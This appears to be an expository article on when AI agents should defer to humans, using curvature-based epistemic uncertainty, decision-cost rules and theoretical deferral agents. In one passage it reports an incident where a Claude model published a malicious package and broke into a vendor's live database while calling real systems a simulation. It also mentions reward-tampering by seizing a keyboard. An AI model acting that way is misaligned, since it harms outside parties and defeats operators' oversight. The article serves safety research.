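# Using curvature-based epistemic uncertainty to decide when AI agents should defer to humans

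## Agents, deferral and the two kinds of uncertainty

Curvature-based epistemic uncertainty is an estimate of how unsure a trained neural network is because it has seen too little data. Researchers compute it from the curvature of the training loss, the quantity that training minimizes. A small change to the network's parameters raises the loss steeply in some directions and barely changes it in others. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision, could stop and hand a decision to a person when this estimate is high.

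Research on model uncertainty and deferral is decades old, but its application to agents is recent. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, credit the Bayesian treatment of neural networks to work by MacKay and Neal in the 1990s. The theory of classifiers that may refuse to answer goes back to a 1970 paper by Chow. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, surveyed 120 core papers and found almost no agent-focused work from before 2024.

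### How an agent acts

*Trustworthy agents in practice*, a post by Claude's developer, Anthropic, defines an agent as an AI model that directs its own work and tool use, whereas older software would follow a fixed script. The agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats. Given receipts from a business trip, it might transcribe each photo, pull out the amount and vendor, pick an expense category and submit the claim. If the expense system flags a hotel bill as over the nightly cap and the agent doesn't know the cap, it might pause and ask whether to fetch the expense policy before trying again.

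Four parts produce an agent's behaviour: the model, the tools it can call, the environment it runs in, and a harness, meaning the instructions and guardrails around the model. A curvature score would come from the model, and the rule that acts on the score could sit in the harness.

A trajectory is the full sequence of reasoning, actions and observations on one task. Each step builds on the ones before it, so if the agent misreads a receipt at the start, the error carries through to the end. Some steps also cannot be undone. An agent can rewrite a draft, but it cannot unsend a payment, and it may not be able to restore a deleted account. Lin and colleagues conclude that a person can rescue the most before the agent commits to an action, and less as side effects accumulate. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Metric to Active Signal*, similarly object that confidence scores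 attached to finished outputs arrive too late to influence whether the agent calls a tool or asks for help.

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. One model, Claude Mythos 5, decided within about its first 70 actions to publish a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and published it around action 1,400. Fifteen outside machines installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security vendor's live database. In its written reasoning, the model kept describing all this as a simulation. Yet when Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each tool output on its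 own, they judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real in about 1% of its actions.

Anthropic also replayed the transcript, paused it at many points and asked the model whether it might be affecting real systems. Shortly after the decision to upload, about 88% of answers acknowledged the possibility, but by the time of publication almost none did. Asking the model was therefore useful only early on. Having a working way to stop also mattered. In another of the four incidents, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abort its impossible task but couldn't because the abort command was broken.

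An uncertainty score would not necessarily have prevented any of this behaviour. Anthropic attributed it to biased reasoning and recklessness rather than missing knowledge, and the 79% figure suggests that the model could recognise the evidence well enough. Still, the case is a reason to want a signal that does not depend on the model's own account of itself.

### Deferring, abstaining and clarifying

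An agent that stops can defer, abstain or clarify. It defers (engineers also say "escalates") when it hands the decision to a person. It abstains when it declines to answer or act and doesn't pass the decision to anyone. It clarifies when it asks the user what they meant and then goes on acting.

Suppose a shop runs a customer-service agent that can issue refunds. Deferral takes a staff member's time. Clarification requires another message from the customer and may try their patience. Abstention has almost no downside for a chatbot that answers one question at a time, but an agent that abstains halfway through a task can leave an order cancelled and no money returned. Lin and colleagues note that the standard way of scoring abstention, which plots error against the share of cases answered, leaves out the harm caused by partly completed tasks.

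The simplest deferral rule compares one number with a fixed threshold. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) describes this rule for multiple-choice questions. The model answers alone when its confidence is at least the threshold and otherwise defers to a human. Two quantities describe the result: coverage, the share of questions the model answers, and risk, its error rate on those questions. If the rule uses an uncertainty score instead, the agent defers when the score exceeds the threshold. The right threshold depends on how serious a mistake would be, how much a person's time costs and how often that person would be right.

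Deployed agents already stop and ask without a curvature-based uncertainty score. Anthropic trains Claude on ambiguous situations and rewards it for pausing instead of assuming. The company reports that Claude checks in about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, while users interrupt only slightly more often. This is evidence that Claude's pausing responds to difficulty, but the rate doesn't show whether Claude pauses at the steps that would otherwise have gone wrong.

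Zhang and colleagues rank the possible responses by sophistication, from abstaining, to diagnosing the source of the uncertainty, to asking questions chosen to reduce it. Diagnosing the source requires more than a single uncertainty score.

### An unfamiliar request and an ambiguous one

A shop's refund agent receives two messages. One customer wants a refund for a gift subscription whose recipient has moved abroad. The shop has a policy for this, but the agent's training data included no such case. Another customer writes "please refund my order, it came yesterday", but two of this customer's orders came yesterday, a lamp and a kettle.

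The subscription request produces epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge. More data could reduce it, and a few hundred decided cases of the same type would probably teach the agent the policy. The lamp-or-kettle message produces aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the case itself, so even a million more training examples would not reveal which parcel this customer had in mind.

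Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the same contrast with two examples. Before a coin lands, even the best model of it can give only probabilities. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but a dictionary would settle the question. Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that the distinction may be irrelevant to a system that must decide immediately, since it will pick the most likely option either way. It matters when the system can refuse, delay or look for information, and an agent can do all three. With the kettle customer, the agent should ask for clarification. With the subscription, it should look up the policy or defer to a colleague who knows it. Asking the customer would waste a turn, because the customer doesn't know the shop's rules either.

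Gillis and Trappenberg call the split between the two kinds of uncertainty a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either kind depending on the model and the information it receives. For example, requiring an order number on the shop's web form would remove the ambiguity between the lamp and the kettle. The distinction is even less clear for agents, because they can act to reduce their own uncertainty. Lin and colleagues describe an unreliable data service whose noise looks irreducible in a single reading but shrinks if the agent queries the service again.

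Hüllermeier and Waegeman divide epistemic uncertainty into two parts. Model uncertainty is doubt about whether the chosen type of model is right, and approximation uncertainty is doubt about how close the trained model comes to the best one of its type. Curvature methods work within one fixed network, so they address approximation uncertainty. If that type of network is wrong for the task, its curvature may not show it.

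### Why one probability is not enough

A classifier usually ends in a softmax, a formula that turns the network's raw scores into positive numbers that sum to one. People read these numbers as probabilities. The refund agent could put 0.5 on "approve" for the subscription and 0.5 on "lamp" for the other message, so a rule that defers whenever the largest number is low can't distinguish the two cases.

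Imagine instead that the shop could consult many versions of the network, with different internal numbers, all fitting the training data about equally well. On the lamp-or-kettle message every version gives 0.5. On the subscription, half of the versions give "approve" a probability of 0.99 and half give it 0.01. The average is 0.5 in both cases, but only on the subscription do the versions disagree. An exact identity, which Lin and colleagues set out, separates the two parts. Write $x$ for the case, $y$ for the outcome and $w$ for the network's internal numbers, and let $H$ be entropy, which for a two-way choice runs from 0 bits (certain) to 1 bit (evenly split):

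$$H\big(\mathbb{E}_w[p(y \mid x, w)]\big) = \mathbb{E}_w\big[H(p(y \mid x, w))\big] + I(y; w \mid x)$$

The left side is the total uncertainty of the averaged prediction. The first term on the right, the aleatoric part, is the average uncertainty within each version. The last term, the mutual information, is the epistemic part and measures how much the versions disagree. The lamp-or-kettle message has 1 bit of aleatoric uncertainty and no epistemic uncertainty. The subscription has about 0.08 bits of aleatoric uncertainty and 0.92 bits of epistemic uncertainty.

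A deployed model is a single version with no others to disagree with, so, as Lin and colleagues point out, the epistemic term is zero by construction and all the uncertainty looks like noise in the case. Worse, the deployed version may be one of those that output 0.99. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate overconfidence with two photographs that an image classifier got wrong while very confident, labelling one "typewriter keyboard" at 83% and the other "stone wall" at 88%.

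The two kinds of uncertainty are even harder to tell apart in language models. According to *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025), a model that lacks the answer tends to spread its probability more evenly, but a model that has the knowledge can also give varied answers when the question is ambiguous or the answer has several correct phrasings. For example, a model that has learned the capital of France still splits its probability between "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris."

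### The valley

Curvature relates to the many versions of the network in that thought experiment. A network computes its output using its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A large model has billions of them. The loss is a single number that measures how badly a given choice of weights fits the training data.

The loss of a network with just two weights can be drawn as a landscape, where each point is a choice of weights and the height is the loss. Training moves downhill and, in this example, stops on the floor of a long valley. Moving sideways up the valley wall raises the loss sharply, so the data rule out weights in that direction. Moving along the floor changes the loss very little. Weights much further along fit the data about as well, so where training stopped is partly an accident.

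Curvature is how fast the loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. It is high across the valley and low along it, and is recorded in a matrix of second derivatives with one entry for every pair of weights. The posterior is the probability distribution over the weights given the training data. It is narrow across the valley and wide along it. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, the posterior narrows as data accumulate, and with unlimited data the epistemic uncertainty vanishes.

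Nobody can compute the exact posterior of a large network, so the Laplace approximation replaces it with a Gaussian centred on the trained weights, wider in directions where the loss curves less. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026) describes this as a post-hoc method, meaning that it is applied after ordinary training and doesn't change the training objective. That is much of its appeal for agents, whose developers are unlikely to retrain a large model just to get an uncertainty score.

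A flat direction makes a prediction uncertain only if moving the weights along it changes the answer to the case at hand. For a routine return of a faulty toaster, every point along the valley floor gives the same answer, because the training data contained plenty of toasters and any weights that got them wrong would have a high loss. For the gift subscription, the answer may change along the floor, and a curvature score should then be high. The score should stay low for the lamp-or-kettle message, since every point on the floor gives the same even split. It would also stay low if the order database were out of date. Lin and colleagues observe that looking inside the model cannot provide an estimate of errors that come from tools and surroundings.

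### Judging a score

Three measures recur in the research on such scores.

- AUROC is the chance that an uncertainty score ranks a random wrong case above a random right one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.
- Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the observed rate of success, which researchers usually estimate by sorting predictions into bins of similar confidence.
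- Negative log-likelihood is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. Lower is better, and confident mistakes cost the most.

A confidence score can be well calibrated and still not help an agent decide which requests to defer. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every request, and succeeds on 80% of them, has no calibration error. But its AUROC is 0.5, because identical scores can't separate likely successes from likely failures. For deferral, ranking requests by their chance of failure matters first, and calibration becomes important when the threshold needs to correspond to a known error rate.

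A useful trigger for the refund agent would have to rise in the subscription case and stay low in the toaster case, before the money leaves the account. It would also have to need little enough compute to run at each step where something could go wrong. Can an agent use a number derived from curvature to decide when to stop and ask?

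## When handing a decision to a person pays

The refund agent should hand a decision to a colleague when the mistakes this prevents would cost more than the colleague's time. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent decides the case wrongly, $h$ the probability that the person does, $L$ the cost of a wrong decision and $c$ the cost of a review. Acting alone costs $pL$ on average. Deferring costs $hL + c$, since the shop pays for every review and still bears the person's own mistakes. So deferring is cheaper when

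$$(p - h)\,L > c$$

Suppose a wrong decision costs the shop 200 dollars and a review costs 5. The agent has a 10% chance of mishandling the gift subscription because it never learned the policy, while a colleague who knows the policy gets such cases wrong 2% of the time. Deferring reduces the expected loss by 16 dollars, for a net gain of 11 after paying for the review. In another case, a customer denies receiving a parcel, and the carrier's delivery scans are wrong one time in ten. The agent's chance of error is again 10%, but the colleague reads the same scans and is wrong just as often, so the shop pays 5 dollars for a review that doesn't reduce the expected loss.

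| Source of the agent's error | $p$ | $h$ | Cost of acting | Cost of deferring | Gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance that the person does not share | 10% | 2% | 20 | 9 | 11 |
| Noise that the person also faces | 10% | 10% | 20 | 25 | −5 |
| A very noisy case, with a little ignorance | 30% | 29% | 60 | 63 | −3 |
| Ignorance, in an area the person knows even less well | 10% | 15% | 20 | 35 | −15 |

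If the agent has only its error rate $p$ to go on and may defer just one of the four cases, it will pick the 30% one and lose money. This is the argument for using epistemic uncertainty as the trigger. If the person sees the same information as the agent and already knows everything the agent could learn from more data, the person's error rate $h$ comes only from noise, and $p - h$ is the part of the agent's error rate that comes from ignorance. Deferring then saves money when that part exceeds $c/L$, which is 2.5 percentage points with these costs.

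The person's error rate matters as much as the agent's. Adding a percentage point to $h$ lowers the value of deferring by 2 dollars, and adding a point to $p$ raises it by the same amount. If tiredness or a backlog raised the colleague's error rate on subscriptions from 2% to 8%, the agent would do better to decide alone, but no measurement of the agent would show that the colleague's rate had changed.

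### Chow's rule and its epistemic counterpart

Chow's rule, the oldest of this kind, doesn't take the person into account. It comes from work on classifiers that may refuse to answer. Each refusal has a fixed cost, and the classifier refuses whenever its chance of error exceeds that cost. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the two-class version. If an error costs 1 and a refusal costs 0.2, the classifier answers "yes" when the probability of "yes" is above 0.8, "no" when it is below 0.2, and refuses in between. In the shop example, Chow's rule sets $h$ to zero and defers whenever $p$ exceeds 2.5%, so every case in the table would go to a colleague.

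Chow also assumed that the classifier has the true probabilities. Such a classifier would have no epistemic uncertainty, so the rule would reject cases only because of noise. Real classifiers estimate the probabilities, and *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that the rule performs poorly when the estimates are far off.

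In *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, Franc and Paplham (2025) built a predictor that refuses to answer when its expected regret is too high. Regret is the predictor's loss minus the loss of the best predictor one could build knowing exactly how the data are generated. They prove that this rule is optimal when the penalty for an answer is its regret and the penalty for a refusal is fixed.

Their running example shows how much the two rules can differ. A predictor estimates a number $y$ from a number $x$ by fitting a straight line to ten examples, most of them with $x$ near zero. The noise has variance $0.1 + 0.04(x+8)^2$, so it is smallest at $x = -8$. With a penalty of 1 for refusing, a rule based only on noise has the predictor answer when $x$ is between about −12.7 and −3.3, where there is almost never a training example. That is the right choice if the predictor has the true line,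 but a bad one if it estimated the line from ten points elsewhere. Under the epistemic rule, the predictor instead answers near the training examples, however noisy they are.

The mutual information from the previous section is an expected regret, with error measured by log loss. A curvature method that estimates it therefore estimates roughly the right quantity, but the score is in bits, and comparing it with $c/L$ requires converting it to an error rate first.

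Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, prove that the two rules are the ends of one family. Total uncertainty is the best score for minimizing errors among the cases the model keeps, and the epistemic part alone is the best score for minimizing avoidable errors among them. With limits on both errors and avoidable errors, the best score is a weighted sum in which the epistemic part counts at least as much as the aleatoric part. For an agent, the choice between these goals depends on what happens after it declines a case. Total uncertainty is the right trigger if a refusal closes the case with a fixed penalty, while the epistemic part is the right trigger if a person then has to decide the same case with the same noisy evidence.

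### How much the split adds in practice

In *Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition*, Peale, Devic and colleagues (2026) turned this reasoning into a router that can use a cheap model's answer, pay a fee to consult an expert, or abstain at a fixed penalty. The cheap model's expected loss is the sum of an irreducible part, which the expert would also incur, and a reducible part, which consulting the expert replaces with the fee. The router picks the option with the lowest expected cost. If abstaining cost the shop 12 dollars, the router would defer the subscription, where deferring costs 9 dollars and acting costs 20, and abstain on the missing parcel, where deferring costs 25 and acting costs 20.

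To estimate the two parts, Peale and colleagues needed several independent human labels for each example. They grouped examples by the model's predicted class and confidence, then measured within each group how much the labellers disagreed and how far the model's predictions were from their labels. On synthetic data, where the two parts varied separately, routing on reducible loss clearly beat routing on total uncertainty. On three real datasets, one of images and two of sentence pairs, it added little once the model was well calibrated, because cases with high total loss also tended to have high irreducible loss. Peale and colleagues suspect that the training process or their own grouping caused this correlation, since the amount of label noise did vary in the data. They recommend checking whether the split matters before building a router that uses it.

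Their theory also assumes an expert who is at least as good as the model everywhere. People are often not.

### Learning to defer

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give the example of a model that screens for melanoma and can pass cases to a doctor. The model learns that it is very inaccurate on melanomas without pigment, so it passes them on. If the doctor is even worse at spotting them, however, the model should make the decision despite its uncertainty. A trigger based only on epistemic uncertainty would also get this wrong, because the model's uncertainty may come from having seen too few examples, and the trigger doesn't account for the doctor's accuracy.

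Their remedy, which they named learning to defer, is to train the model on the performance of the whole system. Let $s_i$ be 1 if the model passes on case $i$ and 0 if it decides. The quantity to minimize is

$$\sum_i \Big[(1 - s_i)\,\ell(y_i, \text{model}_i) + s_i\,\ell(y_i, \text{person}_i) + s_i\,\gamma\Big]$$

where $\ell$ is the loss of a decision given the true answer $y_i$ and $\gamma$ is a charge for each deferral. Madras and colleagues prove that if the person's loss is the same on every case, this objective reduces to ordinary rejection with a fixed cost. So Chow's setting is the special case in which it makes no difference which cases the person receives.

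In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) derived the best rule for the case where all errors are equally bad and review carries no penalty. The system should defer when the person is at least as likely to be right as the model's top answer, which is $p \ge h$ in the notation above. Adding a penalty for review leads back to the cost rule. They also showed how to train such a system on a record of the person's past decisions by giving a classifier an extra output that means "defer".

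Comparing two separately built confidence estimates can still fall short, as a toy example shows. There are two groups of cases, the person is perfect on the larger group, and the model can only draw a straight line. A model trained alone is fitted to both groups and separates neither. If it is trained together with the deferral rule, it leaves the larger group to the person and fits the smaller one well. A curvature score computed after training can't produce this division of labour because the weights are already fixed, but it doesn't need a record of the person's decisions, which a shop with a new agent may not have.

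A person can also outperform the best possible model. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) attributes this to the person seeing features of the case that the model never receives. If the colleague can phone the carrier's depot, the missing parcel case is worth deferring, but an epistemic trigger would miss it because no amount of training data would have helped the agent. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) recommends deferring when a case is ambiguous in a way that favours the expert.

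So deferring wherever the model is most uncertain is not optimal in general, for either kind of uncertainty. Along with any score computed from the agent, the shop needs an estimate of $h$ for each type of case, even a crude one from past reviews.

### Clarify, look up or defer

The cost rule also applies to the agent's other options. The agent should choose the one with the lowest total cost, including the expected cost of any remaining error. For the customer who bought both a lamp and a kettle, guessing is wrong half the time, so at 200 dollars per error it costs 100 dollars on average. Handing the decision to a colleague who also has to guess adds 5 dollars, for a total of 105. Asking the customer might cost the equivalent of 1 dollar in lost patience and leave a 1% chance of misunderstanding, for a total of 3 dollars.

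For the gift subscription, asking the customer leaves the error rate at 10%. If the written policy covers the case, a 50-cent lookup cuts the error rate to 2% and brings the total expected cost to $4.50, half the $9 cost of deferring. If the policy doesn't cover the case and somebody has to judge whether an exception is fair, the lookup doesn't reduce the error rate, and deferring is the best choice. The agent should therefore ask the user when intent is unclear, retrieve information when a fact is missing, and defer to a person when the decision requires a judgement it cannot make.

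*Designing for Doubt* (2026) describes a similar scheme. The agent asks a clarifying question when there is a gap in the specification, runs a limited check, such as querying a state again, when there is a gap in verification, and hands off when there is a gap in authority. It also hands off when the check doesn't settle the matter, and it must give the person what they need to take over. Unlike the other gaps, an authority gap need not involve uncertainty. An agent may be sure that a 900-dollar refund is right and still not be allowed to issue it. No uncertainty score will catch that case, so the harness needs a fixed rule for it.

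Customer-service agents also need a rule for which source of information to try first. A routing prompt in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) tells the agent to use tools, policy text or a calculation whenever one of them could supply the answer, and to ask the user only what only the user can settle.

Language models are not good at telling these situations apart unaided. *EARS* (2026) cites a benchmark, ConfuseBench, on which they struggled to identify the root cause of their uncertainty. Having the model report two numbers instead of one appears to help. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026), the agent reports at each step how confident it is in its action and, separately, how incomplete the user's request seems. It asks for clarification when the second number passes a threshold. Matsnev tested five models on simulated shopping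 and household tasks, half of them deliberately underspecified. On the household tasks, the F1 score for asking at the right times (which penalizes both missed and needless questions) was 73% higher than for a version of the agent that reported a single confidence number. This shows the value of separating the sources of uncertainty, but both numbers are self-reported, so whether a curvature score could separate them remains open.

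### The objection that the split breaks down

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) argue in *Position* that the division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty does not suit interactive agents, partly because researchers define the terms in conflicting ways. Suppose a model has narrowed a yes-or-no question down to two hypotheses, "certainly yes" and "certainly no". Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if it means disagreement among the plausible hypotheses, but close to its minimum if it means the number of hypotheses still plausible, since only two are left.

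Kirchhof and colleagues also argue that uncertainty can change category during a conversation. The agent's doubt about the lamp and the kettle is irreducible given the message it has, but becomes reducible once the agent can ask a question. Any doubt left when it runs out of questions is irreducible again, unless it thinks of another one. They want researchers to study underspecified requests as a source of uncertainty in their own right. Such requests are common. In a finding they cite, 56% of the test questions in a well-known set of Google queries were ambiguous.

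Much of this difficulty goes away once the definition of epistemic uncertainty states what would reduce it. If epistemic uncertainty is what more training data would remove, the lamp-or-kettle doubt stays aleatoric, even though the agent can settle it by asking a question. Paplhám and colleagues similarly conclude that researchers must state which decision an estimate is meant to support. For deferral, the decision depends on whether the person would do better than the agent, whatever the uncertainty is called. Kirchhof and colleagues accept that the two terms remain useful if authors define them. They also accept that a plain number is better than a verbal explanation when software has to compare it with a threshold, as a deferral trigger does.

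Their third argument is harder to answer. They cite experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues in which estimates of the two uncertainties, across many methods, had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. If the two estimates rise and fall together, separating them gains nothing. Paplhám and colleagues reply that the true quantities may be correlated too, for instance when a model errs mostly on ambiguous inputs, so the correlation doesn't prove that the estimates are bad. That seems right, but it doesn't justify using a curvature score to trigger deferral. Where ignorance and noise rise together, total uncertainty ranks cases almost as well and takes much less computation. A curvature score has the most to offer where they don't, as in a shop that keeps adding new products and policies.

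### How models escalate on their own

DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, measured how language models decide whether to hand a decision to a human when no uncertainty score guides them. They asked eight models from four families to predict recorded human decisions on hotel bookings, loan applications, abusive comments and film preferences. Most prompts stated how accurate a simple rule had been on similar cases, for example 91%. After predicting, the model chose whether to act on its answer or escalate to a human. DiSorbo and Ju varied the stated accuracy to find the level at which each model escalated half the time, which they treat as its implicit threshold.

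The human's recorded choice was the correct answer by definition, so $h = 0$ in the cost rule, and the agent should escalate when its accuracy is below $1 - c/L$. That threshold is 75% if an error costs four times as much as a review, and 97.5% with the shop's costs. The models' implicit thresholds ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B, which tended to escalate even when the hint implied near-certainty. Neither size nor family predicted the threshold. GPT-5-nano, a smaller model from the same family as GPT-5-mini, had a threshold of 91%.

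DiSorbo and Ju then removed the hints and used each model's escalation rate to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. The model was overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). Averages hid much of the error in these estimates. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its true accuracy of 78%, but its estimates ranged from 38 points too low on some loan applications to 27 points too high on some comments. Such errors effectively shift the deferral threshold. At the shop's costs and a 2% human error rate, the agent should defer when its error rate is above 4.5%. If it underestimates that rate by 5 points, it will keep every case with a true error rate up to 9.5%.

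Telling a model the costs helped mainly when it could also reason at length. With errors four times as costly as reviews, Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice in 62% of cases at baseline, 64% when told the costs, 62% when allowed to reason at length, and 79% with both. For GPT-5-mini, doing both raised accuracy on these choices from 65% to 87%. Fine-tuning worked best. DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B to read the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio, and compare the result with the cost of escalating. It then chose correctly almost every time, including on film preferences, which were not in its training data.

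Without the hint, the same model made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and did the arithmetic correctly with it. Its decisions were right about 84% of the time overall but only 48% to 68% at the cost ratio of four, where the exact accuracy matters most. So the models can learn the decision rule easily but lack a trustworthy estimate of $p$. A curvature score would have to supply that estimate, and these results don't show that it can. The eight models are also older, and their individual thresholds probably don't carry over to newer systems.

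### An explicit option to quit

A simpler approach is to tell the agent that it may stop. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues tested this with 12 models in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025). They used ToolEmu, in which a language model simulates tools such as bank accounts, smart locks and medical records. Each of its 144 tasks has a harmless but underspecified instruction that could lead to damage. Another language model graded safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3.

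Just telling the agent it could quit raised safety by 0.17 points on average. A stricter prompt, which required the agent to quit if it could not rule out harm or needed more information to act safely, raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Results varied widely by model. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks, and its safety score rose from 1.0 to 2.2 with almost no change in helpfulness. GPT-4o's safety score doubled, but its helpfulness fell from 1.16 to 0.85. Llama 3.1 8B never quit under the stricter prompt and became no safer.

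Quitting reduced helpfulness only slightly, partly because of the benchmark's design. Every task is underspecified, so stopping is nearly always defensible, and the study could not measure how often an agent would quit a clear and harmless task. The grading also favours inaction, since an agent that quit every task immediately would earn full marks for safety. Most models scored only about 1 out of 3 for helpfulness to begin with, so their scores had little room to fall.

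In one illustration, a user asks for their entire Bitcoin balance to be sent to the address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses. The agent with the mild prompt notes the ambiguity in its written reasoning, decides that being helpful means finishing the task, and sends the money to the first address. The agent with the strict prompt also notices the ambiguity, but its instructions require it to stop, so it asks which address the user meant.

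## What theory guarantees to an agent that defers under uncertainty

Prompts and cost rules can make an agent stop more often, but they don't guarantee that it will never make a ruinous mistake. Several theorists have tried to prove that an agent can avoid irreversible harm by handing over control when it doesn't know enough to predict the outcome, while needing help less and less often.

These proofs need a person because an agent that learns only by trial can't know what an action does until it takes it. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) consider an agent that is certain to become optimal in every computable environment. Such an agent has to keep trying everything. They prove that if no course of action brings near-maximal reward forever, then with probability 1 the agent ends up either destroyed or so incapacitated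 that it can no longer destroy itself. Their remedy is a mentor, a person or trusted program that chooses actions for the agent when it defers.

### Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that works as follows at each step.

1. The agent holds a list of world-models. Each one predicts the next observation and reward from the whole history and the agent's next action. Bayes' rule shifts weight towards the models that have predicted well.
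2. The agent keeps the heaviest models until together they hold more than a fraction $\beta$ of the total weight, say 95%.
3. For every plan, it computes the expected discounted reward under each kept model and takes the lowest figure. It prefers the plan whose lowest figure is highest, and that figure is the pessimistic value.
4. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, in proportion to their weights, and computes what that mentor would earn in that world. It defers if the result beats the pessimistic value by more than a random positive margin, or if the pessimistic value is zero.

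Suppose the refund agent has kept two world-models. Approving the gift subscription earns 0.8 under one and 0 under the other, while refusing earns 0.3 under both. The pessimistic value is therefore 0 for approving and 0.3 for refusing, so the agent prefers to refuse. If the sampled mentor would earn 0.7, the agent defers when the random margin is below 0.4, the difference between 0.7 and 0.3. If the margin is drawn uniformly between 0 and 2, as in one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the agent defers only 20% of the time and otherwise refuses the refund by itself. So safety comes mostly from planning for the worst case, and the mentor's main role is to stop a cautious agent from missing good options.

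Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's expected reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring goes to zero. Both results hold only in the limit, with no convergence rate given.

Their safety theorem concerns an event $E$ that has never happened before, such as the agent emptying the shop's bank account. The true world-model has a twin that makes identical predictions until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever. No earlier evidence can distinguish the two, so until $E$ happens the twin doesn't lose weight relative to the true model. If $\beta$ is high enough, the twin stays among the kept models, and every plan that would immediately cause $E$ has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then chooses a different plan, or defers if all plans score zero, without anyone having to describe $E$ to it in advance.

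With $w_E$ as the twin's prior weight, the probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time on its own is at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{w_E}$$

If the twin starts with 1% of the weight, this number is negative at $\beta = 0.95$, so the theorem guarantees nothing, whereas at $\beta = 0.9999$ it is 99%. An agent that is "95% pessimistic" may therefore have no protection against a disaster it considers very unlikely. The theorem also stops applying once the mentor has caused $E$, because $E$ then has a precedent.

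Cohen and Hutter also describe two world-models that fit the same history equally well, provided the operators have always typed honest scores. In the first, the reward is the number entered at a certain keyboard. In the second, it is how satisfied the operators are. Only the first predicts a high reward for seizing the keyboard, so an agent that plans for the worse of the two predictions has no reason to try it.

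### Deferring with the leftover probability

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, tied deferral directly to disagreement. Their agent imitates a person instead of maximizing reward. It keeps the most plausible models of how the person decides and, for each action $a$, takes the lowest probability that any kept model $\pi$ gives it. It acts with those probabilities and defers with whatever is left over:

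$$P(\text{defer}) = 1 - \sum_a \min_{\pi}\, \pi(a)$$

For the gift subscription, where the models split between 0.99 and 0.01 for "approve", the lowest probability for each action is 0.01. These sum to 0.02, so the agent defers 98% of the time. For the lamp-or-kettle message, the lowest probability for each action is 0.5. These sum to 1, so the agent never defers. The rule responds to epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty, so something else must prompt the agent to ask which parcel the customer meant.

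They tested the rule in a simulated travel agency whose clients quit if their restaurant recommendations stop matching their tastes. The agent began with about half a million candidate models of the employee it was imitating. In 20 runs of 32,768 time steps, roughly 12,000 of which involved a request, the agent deferred an average of 487 times per run and no client quit. However, the candidates included the true model and were few enough to search.

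The minimum matters because an average over the models would constrain the agent much less. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, studied agents that maximize a flawed reward while staying statistically close to a Bayesian imitation of trusted people. In an unfamiliar situation, the imitation can't rule out actions those people would never take, so it assigns them some probability, and the reward-maximizer exploits this. The researchers found a mild version of the problem when they fine-tuned the language model Mixtral. They could not test the cautious imitator as a replacement, because its exact form takes too much computation. For a curvature method, this is an argument for treating disagreement between plausible weights as a reason to defer, rather than just averaging their predictions and acting on the result.

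### The Golden Handcuffs agent

An agent that maximizes expected value can still be cautious if it believes it could lose a great deal. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) built an agent whose true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but whose prior allows rewards as low as $-L$, where $L$ is large. The agent plans by expected value over all its world-models. In familiar situations, a long record of good rewards has reduced the weight of models that predict $-L$. In a new situation, some models that fit the whole history still predict $-L$ from now on. The agent therefore assigns disaster a small probability, which affects its plan because it is multiplied by $L$.

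The agent returns control to a mentor whenever its predicted value is $-1$ or lower. If $q$ is the probability of receiving $-L$ forever, and the best alternative is worth 1, the predicted value is at most $1 - (L+1)q$. This bound reaches $-1$ when $q = 2/(L+1)$, so the choice of $L$ sets the probability at which the agent is certain to defer. With $L = 999$, a 0.2% chance of receiving $-L$ forever is enough.

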